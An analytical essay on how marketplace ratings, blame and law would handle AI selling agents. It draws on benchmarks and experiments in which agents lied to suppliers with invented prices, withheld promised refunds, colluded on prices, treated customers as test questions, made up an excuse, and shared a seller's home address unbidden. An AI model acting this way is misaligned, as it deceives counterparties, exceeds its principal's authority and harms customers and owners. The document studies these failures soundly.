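Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the September models avoided cartels but cheated in other ways. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But after paying $1.35 per soda, it told a second supplier that the first was charging $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to pull. Models often misremember prices,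 so Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

### What the instruction to make money explains

Andon tells the agent in its prompt that its primary goal is to maximize profits and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Refusing refunds is arguably what the agent's employer asked for, but promising a refund and keeping the money goes further, because the prompt contains no instruction to lie. Agents in the Arena could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automated reply, which made no promises.

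The models all had the same goal, so the instruction can't explain why they behaved so differently. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds, Opus 5.5 turned down cartels, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Those differences presumably come from training. Andon could test how much the instruction contributes by rerunning the same models with one added sentence about treating customers fairly. In the repair market, GPT-5.1 went from cheating nearly always to hardly ever after a similar change to its instructions.

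Many of the models also suspected that the customers weren't real. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth after treating customers' complaints as test questions, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model also recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. Complaints aren't part of that formula, and a model that recalls it can tell. Such a model might treat real customers better, or it might mistake a real complaint for another test.

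No real person lost anything in these simulations. In a real market with ratings, only some of the same conduct would show up in a seller's record.

| Conduct | Who loses | Who could leave a rating | Would the rating record the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or withholding a refund | Customer | Customer | Yes |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Customers | Customers | Only as a complaint about high prices |
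| Breaking a truce with rivals | Rivals | Customers, who now pay less | No |
| Inventing a competitor's quote | Supplier | Supplier, if the site lets it rate buyers | Only if the supplier finds out |
| Paying a fraudulent wholesaler | The agent's owner | The owner, who could rate the wholesaler | Not in the agent's own record |

A reputation system would therefore have the best chance of improving how these agents handle refunds. Cartels would be harder to deter, because customers who find similar prices at every machine may not suspect anything, even after an increase like Opus 4.8's, which raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after one agreement. If customers do complain, they will probably complain about all the sellers, which gives no single seller a reason to stop. Ratings could even reward a seller for breaking its word to rivals, since customers benefit when it undercuts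 the agreed price, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by a cent.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market for real belongings that Anthropic ran with 69 employees in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without checking back with anyone. In the market whose deals were real, they agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterwards to swap the goods.

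Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone in the real market and in one of the others. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Haiku negotiated over people's real belongings, but its deals were never carried out. Participants didn't know about the difference in models until after they had answered a survey.

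People did worse when their agent was Haiku rather than Opus. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Haiku's clients didn't seem to notice. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06, both very close to the fair midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

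However, Anthropic can't rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. It estimated that people rated deals made by Opus about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Some participants may have noticed that they did better with one agent, but too few to show up clearly in a small survey.

Project Deal had no reputation system, but its survey suggests that if clients had rated their own agents, Opus and Haiku would probably have received similar scores, and later users would have had no reason to avoid Haiku. Participants could even compare four outcomes for the same belongings, whereas an ordinary user normally sells a broken bike once and never learns that another agent could have got $27 more.

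As with the underpriced laptop, buyers' ratings could favor the agent that gets its seller a worse price. A buyer who gets the bike for $38 has more reason to be pleased than one who pays $65, so sellers represented by Haiku might earn better ratings than sellers represented by Opus.

Ratings would have missed some of the harm, because a marketplace invites feedback after a trade, so nobody rates an agent for a trade it failed to arrange. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals.

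A marketplace could detect weak agents by comparing prices instead. Anthropic did this by letting different agents sell the same object, which is impossible for most secondhand goods. But a site that sells thousands of identical phones could compare the average prices different agents get, if it records which agent handled each sale.

One participant gave his agent a reason to be kind, explaining that his customers were coworkers and that he wanted them to think of him "as nice and not a haggler". Others asked their agents to bargain hard. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these sellers had set. The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic didn't measure whether friendly agents improved coworkers' opinions of their owners.

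Claude invented some details. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. The visit went ahead, and a rating would have reflected how it went rather than the false excuse. In a less friendly market, the same habit could lead an agent to make up a reason for selling or a history for the goods.

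Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they had all volunteered, and most of the goods were cheap. They were also colleagues, so a dishonest seller would have had to face the buyer at work. Strangers with more at stake might give their agents very different instructions.

### A shop that was too generous

Before Project Deal, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small real-world vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in 2025. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) reports that the agent was instructed to "generate profits". The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could research products, chat with customers, change prices and stock items more unusual than office snacks.

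Claudius had the opposite fault to Opus 5. It handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items, according to Anthropic. For the second phase, the company added another AI agent, Seymour, as chief executive, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds.

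The harm fell on the business, and its customers, who could have rated it, would probably have given it five stars.

Ratings would therefore have given Opus 5 a reason to pay refunds, which Vending-Bench did not, but they would also have encouraged Claudius to give away even more. The bank balance would reveal Claudius's giveaways but count Opus 5's unpaid refunds as profit. An owner who watches both ratings and the balance has a better chance of catching either fault, although a low balance doesn't show whether the agent was too generous or bought the wrong snacks.

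Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses that agents invent themselves and run on the open internet. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen, including one that prints funeral programs the same day. In early December 2026, the businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each business was losing money. With so few customers, it is too early to tell how these agents would respond to reviews from strangers.

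### A stranger at the seller's home

In September 2026, Meta's Muse arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace, which already used ratings. The seller, technology reviewer Matt Robb, had let Muse answer his Marketplace messages. Muse gave a buyer Robb's pickup address and settled the deal, and the buyer turned up at his home unexpectedly, according to *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026), which draws on screenshots and an account that Robb posted online.

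Muse wasted the buyer's trip, agreed to a low price, and took away Robb's control over who knew where he lived. The only evidence of the buyer's negative rating is Muse's message to Robb. That rating would reflect the wasted trip but not Robb's loss of privacy.

If Robb had been home and handed over the goods, the buyer would have had no complaint and might have left a good rating, even though Muse had given out the address without Robb's knowledge and accepted too little money.

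The rating also does little to warn other sellers, because it appears on Robb's account, where buyers look. People deciding whether to let Muse answer their messages have no reason to look there. The bad rating would stay on Robb's account even if he switched Muse off at once. As a technology reviewer, he could also warn people by posting screenshots and getting press coverage, which someone selling one old laptop usually can't do.

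## Experiments on whom people blame when a task is delegated

The buyer who waited outside Robb's home could rate only Robb's account, even though Muse had arranged the pickup. How harshly people rate a seller in that position depends partly on whom they blame. Economists have studied this by letting people pass selfish decisions to someone else, and more recently to software. Passing the decision to another person usually reduces the blame on the person who delegated it, but studies of delegating to machines have found conflicting results.

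### Hiring someone else to be selfish

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Someone who would have felt mean keeping all the money could hire an agent willing to keep it for them.

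Bartling and Fischbacher (*Shifting the Blame*, 2012) measured how people who lose out from a decision divide the blame for it. Each group of four had 20 points to share. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave 9 each to the decision-maker and a second player, and 1 each to the other two. The decision-maker could choose a split or pass the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse. One of the two losers could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others. In another version, the decision-maker could delegate only to a computerized die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

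| Who chose the unfair split | Points the decision-maker lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decision-maker, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the decision-maker's punishment by about 70%, and most of the blame moved to the person who made the choice. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive, since only 17% of decision-makers delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned decision-makers the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Over ten rounds, the losers became no harsher on delegators, and delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

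Like an AI selling agent, the die has nothing to lose, so any effective punishment has to fall on the person who used it. People who made an unfair outcome more likely by using the die lost about a third fewer points than people who chose the unfair split themselves. This does not fit Bartling and Fischbacher's suggestion that people divide blame according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the unfair outcome, and assign none to chance itself. Under that rule, the person who used the die should take all the blame.

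Delegation can also backfire when the agent only delivers bad news. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be split. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split and it was possible to shift the blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily, because of how the spokesperson delivered the message. A seller who decides to refuse a refund and has an AI agent write the refusal is in a similar position, although the experiment used human spokespeople.

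### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a two as a six gained them four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them. Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, had nearly identical results.

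| How the rolls were reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| By a program following rules | State what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By a program copying examples | Pick one of three sets of past reports | About 50% |
| By a program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

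The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Anyone who chose a middle setting out of indecision was counted as a partial cheat, so the 15% figure probably understates people's honesty somewhat. The fall from 95% to 75% is harder to attribute to indecision, because participants who wrote rules had to specify every false report.

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating is morally uncomfortable because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. A vague goal reduces this discomfort. A seller using rules would have to type something like "say the battery is new" to get a false claim into the laptop listing. A seller who types "maximize profit" hasn't asked for a lie and may not expect one. If the agent then falsely claims the battery is new, the seller gets the extra $20 and can honestly say the claim was never their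 idea. The seller can keep this excuse for the next sale by not reading the listing.

Most people who give such an instruction probably mean no harm, since they are selling to get a good price. This makes the problem harder to police, because a careless seller and a calculating one could give the same three-word instruction.

Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. Only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and participants asked for no more cheating from AI agents than from human ones. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a second task, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them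 money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%.

Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness helped only a little, except with GPT-4. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. A marketplace could hardly write such a ban for every lie a seller might want to tell. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about vague goals should hold for longer because it is about people.

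People can also seek dishonesty through their choice of agent. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If sellers choose AI agents by how much money the agents bring in, developers whose agents exaggerate may attract more customers, even if no seller asks for a lie.

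### Punishing someone who relied on a machine

A seller's excuse is useful only if other people accept it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with logic puzzles. Each participant solved ten puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another player's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The player whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish the participant for the decision.

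Participants were punished significantly less for an agent's bad performance when the agent was an algorithm rather than a person. When the agent did well, it made no difference which it was. Participants don't seem to have anticipated this, since they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

This seems to contradict the experiment with the die, where delegators were punished more for using a device than for using a person. One difference is that the human delegate in the earlier experiment could be punished instead. The motives also differed, since people who rolled the die stood to gain from the unfair split, while those who relied on the algorithm were deciding about someone else's pay and gained nothing from a mistake. The losers may have been more willing to forgive bad judgment than greed, though neither experiment tested this directly.

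*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) fits that explanation fairly well. In the study, people could pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly after getting advice. They considered selfish people more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a human, but punished the two groups equally. So someone who profits from bad behavior may not be punished less for involving an AI. Surveys that ask who is responsible could also overstate how much people will do about it.

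How much freedom an agent has also affects who gets blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with stories in which a person and an AI carry out a hack together. When one party's instructions left the other a moderate amount of freedom, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether human or AI. A seller who gives an agent a vague goal might therefore feel less guilt and also get less blame from buyers. But hacking is an extreme case, and the participants, unlike cheated buyers, had lost nothing.

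### How customers judge a firm after an error

Customers' reactions to a firm resemble marketplace ratings more closely. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments comparing errors by algorithms with errors by employees. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment company, and some of them learned that an error had lost its customers money. Attitudes toward the company averaged 3.63 when a manager had made the error and 4.55 when an algorithm had. Without an error, the scores were 5.31 and 5.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The error therefore lowered the company's score by about 1.7 points when a manager made it and 1.0 points when an algorithm did, a drop roughly 40% smaller.

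Other experiments measured behavior. Participants read about an electronics retailer that had apologized for a fundraising advertisement blaming Covid-19 on a "Chinese virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer, and gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In another experiment, people offered a website 3.2 pieces of career advice after an algorithm's mistake and 2.5 after an employee's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people are more lenient toward algorithms because they see them as less capable of forming intentions, and so hold them less responsible.

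But Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that customers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed more human: when it had human features, used machine learning, did a subjective task, or interacted with people. An AI selling agent often fits all four descriptions. It may have a name like Muse, it learned from data, it decides how to describe a laptop, and it chats with buyers. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails*, similarly point out that chatbots with human-like features raise customers' expectations of competence and accountability.

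Research on service robots suggests the opposite. Two experiments in *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery* found that customers blamed the firm more for a failure when the robot or person serving them was less human-like. Customers who blamed the firm were less forgiving and less satisfied. *The blame shift* (Ryoo, Jeon and Kim, 2024) also concluded that firms are more accountable for failures by robots. But in *Call it robot*, customers judged a self-service machine's failure more kindly when the researchers called the machine a robot instead of an automatic machine, apparently because a robot seemed more capable of acting on its own.

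So when a machine seems mindless, people sometimes forgive the firm and sometimes see it as the only party to blame. Their reaction may depend on where they encounter the failure. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's participants mostly read about mistakes made behind the scenes, whereas a customer facing a robot can see that the firm chose to replace a waiter or clerk. Buyers who chat with a selling agent are closer to that customer, if they know it is an agent. People may also differ in how lenient they are toward algorithms. Malika and Maheswaran propose in *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis* that this depends on whether someone is more interested in people or in things.

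Survey evidence is inconclusive. Sullivan (2026) reports that when a company's AI fails, 38% of consumers blame only the company, 30% blame both the company and the AI tool, 14% blame the AI's vendor, and 18% blame nobody. But in a survey by the consultancy Forrester, more than two in five people said they would blame the AI "answer engine" if a purchase made through one went wrong. The two surveys asked about different situations, since a shopper chooses the answer engine but not the company's chatbot. Both also record how people expect to feel, and the advice experiment showed that this can differ from what they do.

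### Whether buyers know that an AI acted

Buyers can't excuse or blame an agent they don't know about. Robb's buyer thought he was writing to Robb, so he had no reason to make allowances for software. If the seller later explains that an AI wrote the messages, the buyer learns about the agent and its mistake at about the same time. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's participants found out in much the same way, and they were lenient. An apology that blames the AI might therefore work, although buyers who weren't told earlier could also feel tricked.

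*AI-washing* (2025) measured how betrayed people felt by a firm, depending on whether it used AI and what it said about it.

| | Firm says it uses AI | Firm says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 5.06 | 5.51 |
| Firm doesn't use AI | 5.20 | 4.37 |

Firms that used AI and denied it did worst. But firms that admitted using AI still scored 0.69 points higher for betrayal than firms that truthfully said they didn't use it. A seller who thinks buyers are unlikely to find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even though 83% of the consumers in Sullivan's survey consider it important for a brand's AI agent to identify itself. A platform could take the choice away from sellers by labeling every message an agent sends.

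Disclosing supervision might help careful sellers, but probably not those who check the agent's work themselves. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that customers reacted less negatively to an error if the firm had technology supervising the algorithm. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises firms to publicize that kind of supervision, but says of human supervision that "it may be wiser to not publicize it." A seller who reads every message before the agent sends it may get no credit for that when one goes wrong.

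### Excusing a careless seller or punishing a careful one

Buyers rating a seller have to decide what to do with the blame they would have put on the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) uses mock jurors to study a similar problem. Jurors first divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the firm that deployed an AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They then divide it again without the AI. Suppose they first assign 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If they move the AI's 15% to the deployer, the deployer's share rises to 55%. If they instead scale up the other three shares proportionally, the deployer ends up with 47% and the victim with 12%.

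Jurors must assign shares of blame that add up to 100%, but buyers rating a seller don't have to. A buyer who partly blames the software for a false claim can add the software's share to the seller's and leave one star, or ignore it and leave four. Careless sellers could therefore keep good ratings, or careful sellers could get bad ones because of a model's faults.

Even slight leniency could make lying profitable in the laptop example, where a lie that brought in $20 had a 60% chance of drawing a bad rating and an expected loss of $22.80. If one in eight of the buyers who would have left a bad rating excuse the seller instead, the chance drops to 52.5% and the expected loss to $19.95, five cents less than the lie brings in.

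Harsher buyers would have the opposite effect. The table shows the seller's expected result over a hundred listings if the agent invents a claim in five of them. It leaves out the time spent checking.

| Chance that a false claim draws a bad rating | Seller who never checks | Seller who catches four of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (some buyers excuse the seller) | Gains $0.25 | Gains $0.05 |
| 60% | Loses $14.00 | Loses $2.80 |
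| 90% (buyers blame the seller for everything) | Loses $71.00 | Loses $14.20 |

Checking saves the seller $56.80 when buyers are harsh and nothing when they are lenient, compared with $11.20 in the original example. Punishing careful sellers for what they missed is unfair, but it gives them a reason to check or to switch to a better agent, and excusing them removes that reason. But when no reasonable amount of checking would catch a fault, a harsh rating only adds to the seller's losses.

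Sellers may also excuse themselves when an agent makes a mistake. In an experiment by the consultancy BCG, more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals looked for errors in a document (Fortune, 2026). Those who thought a named AI "employee" had written it found fewer errors and tended to blame the AI instead of themselves. A seller who thinks of an agent as a member of staff might check its listings less carefully, regardless of what buyers do.

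On balance, the evidence suggests that people are slightly more lenient, not harsher, when a machine is involved, at least about honest mistakes. Experiments in which people gave up money or effort found either less punishment when a machine was involved or about the same amount. The evidence for harsher treatment comes mainly from customers' judgments of service robots. But people are likely to be less lenient about an agent that chats like a person, and they may not be lenient at all if they think the seller profited on purpose. A false claim about a battery always profits the seller, so buyers may suspect it was deliberate even when it wasn't.

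These studies measured points lost in a game, attitudes, donations, pieces of advice, or opinions about fault, rather than marketplace ratings. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) asked people how likely they would be to complain about a service, which is a little closer to a rating. But it varied how much the firm emphasized investing in AI, and people who say they would complain may never do so. People who leave ratings also face pressures that most of these experiments lacked, such as sympathy for a small seller and fear of retaliation.

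A marketplace such as Facebook could measure the effect directly by labeling automatic replies as AI-written for a random half of the sellers who use them, then comparing the two groups' ratings when a sale goes wrong. It would have to count the buyers who leave no rating, because a buyer who blames the software may say nothing.

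## Rules and law: whether the rating attaches to the seller, the agent or the model

On today's marketplaces, the rating goes to the seller's account, even if the buyer blames both the seller and the software. A platform could also keep a record for the AI agent that handled the sale, or for the model the agent runs on. That choice determines who loses money when an agent lies, and so who has a reason to prevent it.

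### Three places to keep the record

An AI selling agent consists of a language model, a set of instructions and some tools, such as the ability to post listings or issue refunds. The company that built the agent writes some of the instructions, and the seller writes the rest. The repair-market experiment showed how much the instructions matter, and Vending-Bench showed how much the model matters, so a track record for either alone would be a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave.

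| Record attached to | Who gains from a good record | Who can repair a fault | How easily the owner can shed a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's account | The seller | The seller, by checking listings, rewriting instructions or changing agents | With some trouble, since a new account has no history and platforms try to keep banned sellers out |
| Agent (model, instructions and tools) | The company that built it, and the sellers who use it | That company, and the seller for their own instructions | Easily, by renaming the agent, unless the record follows the company |
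| Model or its developer | The developer, and everyone who builds on the model | The developer, by retraining | Easily for one version of a model, but not for a well-known company |

Suppose the agent advertises a "new battery" and the buyer complains that it was worn. The seller may have typed the lie. The company that built the agent may have told it to mention a recent upgrade in every listing, an instruction the seller never saw. Or the model may tend to fill gaps with flattering details. The complaint would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone needs to compare the seller's notes, the agent's instructions and the finished listing. A platform that makes its own agent has all three, but with an outside agent it may have only the listing.

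### Who answers under the platforms' terms

Platforms hold the account's owner responsible for nearly everything. A 2025 version of Amazon's US seller agreement makes sellers "solely responsible for any use of or action taken under your password". Sellers are also responsible for anything they do at Amazon's suggestion, which presumably includes following bad advice from its Seller Assistant.

Airbnb's *Terms of Service for European Users* (2026) makes hosts responsible for anyone they allow to help with hosting. That wording fits a co-host better than software, but another clause makes members responsible for checking any text that Airbnb's own tools generate. Airbnb can also suspend hosts who repeatedly get poor reviews, so a host could lose an account over descriptions that Airbnb's software wrote.

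Meta holds merchants who use its payment service, Meta Pay, responsible for breaches by third parties they engage. It can also withdraw access from an outside company that helps merchants use the service if that company breaks the terms. These terms don't cover Marketplace sellers in general, but they show that a platform can penalize both a merchant and its software supplier for the same fault.

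Platforms also make it harder for sellers to leave a bad record behind. Airbnb bars suspended members from opening a new account or using someone else's. EcomCrew's *Amazon Updates Seller Agreement to Block Account Transfers and Revenue Pledging* reports that, since 24 August 2026, Amazon's agreement has explicitly prohibited sellers from transferring their rights or obligations under it. This makes it riskier to buy an account with a good history. On Facebook Marketplace, the profile summary that Meta introduced in March shows how long a seller has been on Facebook and how many friends they have, so a replacement profile looks new. These measures all apply to account holders, so they wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing a selling agent with a bad reputation and releasing it again under a new name.

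### Selling agents and buying agents

Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, AI agents that access its seller services must identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. Sellers replying to the announcement asked whether the rules covered ordinary software that fetches orders or claims reimbursements.

Identification could help Amazon compare complaints about different agents, though identifying an agent as automated doesn't necessarily reveal its maker or version. The announcement also doesn't specify whether buyers will see the identification. Meta (2025) does tell customers, labeling the chat replies its AI writes for businesses as "generated by AI".

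eBay's best-known rule on AI agents mainly concerns those acting for buyers. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares the old and new clauses. The old one already banned automated access without eBay's permission. The new one, effective from 20 February 2026, adds examples, including "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. It still covers access "for any purpose", so an outside selling agent needs eBay's permission too.

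Amazon also sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over what it called covert access to Amazon's store by a buying agent. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes the March rules as extending that stance to sellers' contracts.

A buying agent's mistake can lower an honest seller's rating. If the agent overlooks the words "battery lasts fifty minutes" in a listing and orders the laptop anyway, the disappointed buyer may give the seller one star. In E-Commerce Times' *AI Buying Agents Raise New Accountability Questions*, Blaine Nielsen, an executive at the retail software firm Rithum, expects the account holder to remain responsible for such purchases. He also warns that shoppers may seek refunds outside the normal return period by claiming they didn't make the purchase themselves.

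### What the law adds

Courts have so far been unreceptive to companies' argument that their software is to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but linked to a page with the opposite policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

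The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada is a large company that put the chatbot on its own website. A tribunal might expect less care from someone who lets Meta's agent sell one old laptop. But in the United States, the buyer of that laptop may not need to prove carelessness. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a description that forms part of the bargain is a promise that the goods will match it, even if the seller meant no harm. If the laptop would have been worth $400 with a new battery but only $300 without one, the buyer can claim $100.

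American law also lets software make binding deals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has enacted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So a seller whose agent accepts $280 after being told to get at least $350 probably has to honor the sale, though the outcome could differ if the buyer knew the agent was exceeding its instructions. The model law lets people out of some mistakes they make while dealing with the other side's software, such as mistyping a number, but this doesn't help a seller whose own agent accepts too low a price.

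California has gone further with AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026. It bars people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it. Because the law covers developers as well as users, it could help move some of the cost of a model's faults away from sellers.

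Liability can also address harm to people who can't leave a rating. If the agent falsely tells buyers that a rival's laptop is stolen, the rival can sue without having bought anything. A photographer can sue over copied pictures. Antitrust authorities can demand the messages in which sellers' agents agreed on a minimum price, whereas customers see only the price. A second California law, AB 325, which also took effect in January 2026, bars companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It could apply to a developer whose agents set prices for competing sellers.

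But most marketplace losses are too small for court. An 80% chance of recovering $100 is worth $80, and a buyer who values their time at $10 an hour would use that up in eight hours of work on the claim, before any court fee. The law is also little help with the unnecessary $40 motherboard repair unless someone becomes suspicious. A regulator could investigate a firm that sells thousands of repaired laptops, but is unlikely to investigate a person who sells one.

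A seller who loses $70 because an agent gave in too easily would have to recover the money from the agent's supplier, since the buyer did nothing wrong. Suppliers limit such claims in their contracts. Amazon, for example, caps its liability at what the seller paid for the relevant service during the previous six months, so the cap for a free tool is zero. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money lost on a bad bargain.

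In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for information that other people provide. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, eBay cited several cases in its favor, including a 2011 ruling that it was not the seller of an allegedly defective product and was immune. Those cases concerned products that other people had listed. It is unsettled whether the law also protects eBay when its own tool adds a false claim to a listing, such as the new battery. A court could decide that eBay helped create the false information and is therefore not protected.

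The law also limits how platforms can punish sellers. EcomCrew's *Amazon's New Contract Terms Target Seller Financing Deals* reports that on 5 August 2026 an arbitrator struck down the clause Amazon uses to keep suspended sellers' money permanently, calling it an unenforceable penalty under Washington law. This is only one award, but a platform that introduced warrants would be wise to keep each deposit in proportion to what a false claim costs the buyer.

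### A reputation that thousands of sellers share

If platforms published a rating for each model, sellers who use the same model would share a reputation, much as the employees of a firm or the members of a profession do. Jean Tirole analyzed shared reputations of this kind in "A Theory of Collective Reputations" (1996).

In Tirole's model, people know only part of an individual's history, so they also judge that person by the group. Some members are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest are honest only when it benefits them. If the group has a bad name, outsiders won't trust even a member whose record looks clean, because they may have missed the bad parts. Opportunistic members then gain little by behaving well, so they cheat, and the group keeps its bad name. New members inherit the distrust, so a temporary burst of corruption can damage a group long after the people responsible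 have left, and a short clean-up may not repair the damage.

With a shared AI model, an individual seller has even less influence on the group. Imagine 10,000 sellers who post equal numbers of listings using a model that invents a claim in 5% of them. If one seller starts catching every invention, the overall rate falls from 5% to 4.9995%. That seller does the extra checking but receives only about a ten-thousandth of the benefit to the model's reputation. If ratings went only to the model, hardly any seller would have a financial reason to check.

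The developer, by contrast, can't check each seller's laptop, but it can correct a fault in every account with one update. This makes recovery easier than in Tirole's model, where each calculating member has to find honesty worthwhile. Buyers may still take time to notice the improvement, and careful sellers would keep losing business until then.

Shared records also reveal faults that individual sellers can't see. If a fault draws a complaint on 1% of sales, someone who sells twenty items a year has only about an 18% chance of receiving even one that year, while ten thousand such sellers would together receive about 2,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that heavy reliance on a few models creates a single point of failure. A platform that pools complaints by model could at least detect such a failure sooner.

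The best arrangement is therefore probably to keep the seller's rating and add a record for the agent or its developer. Carelessness would still lower the seller's rating, while faults that recur across many careful sellers would count against the developer.

### Proposals to rate the agents themselves

Engineers have designed ways to give agents records of their own. The most developed is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain proposed in August 2025. It sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identifier linked to a file that describes it, another collects feedback from clients, and a third records the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

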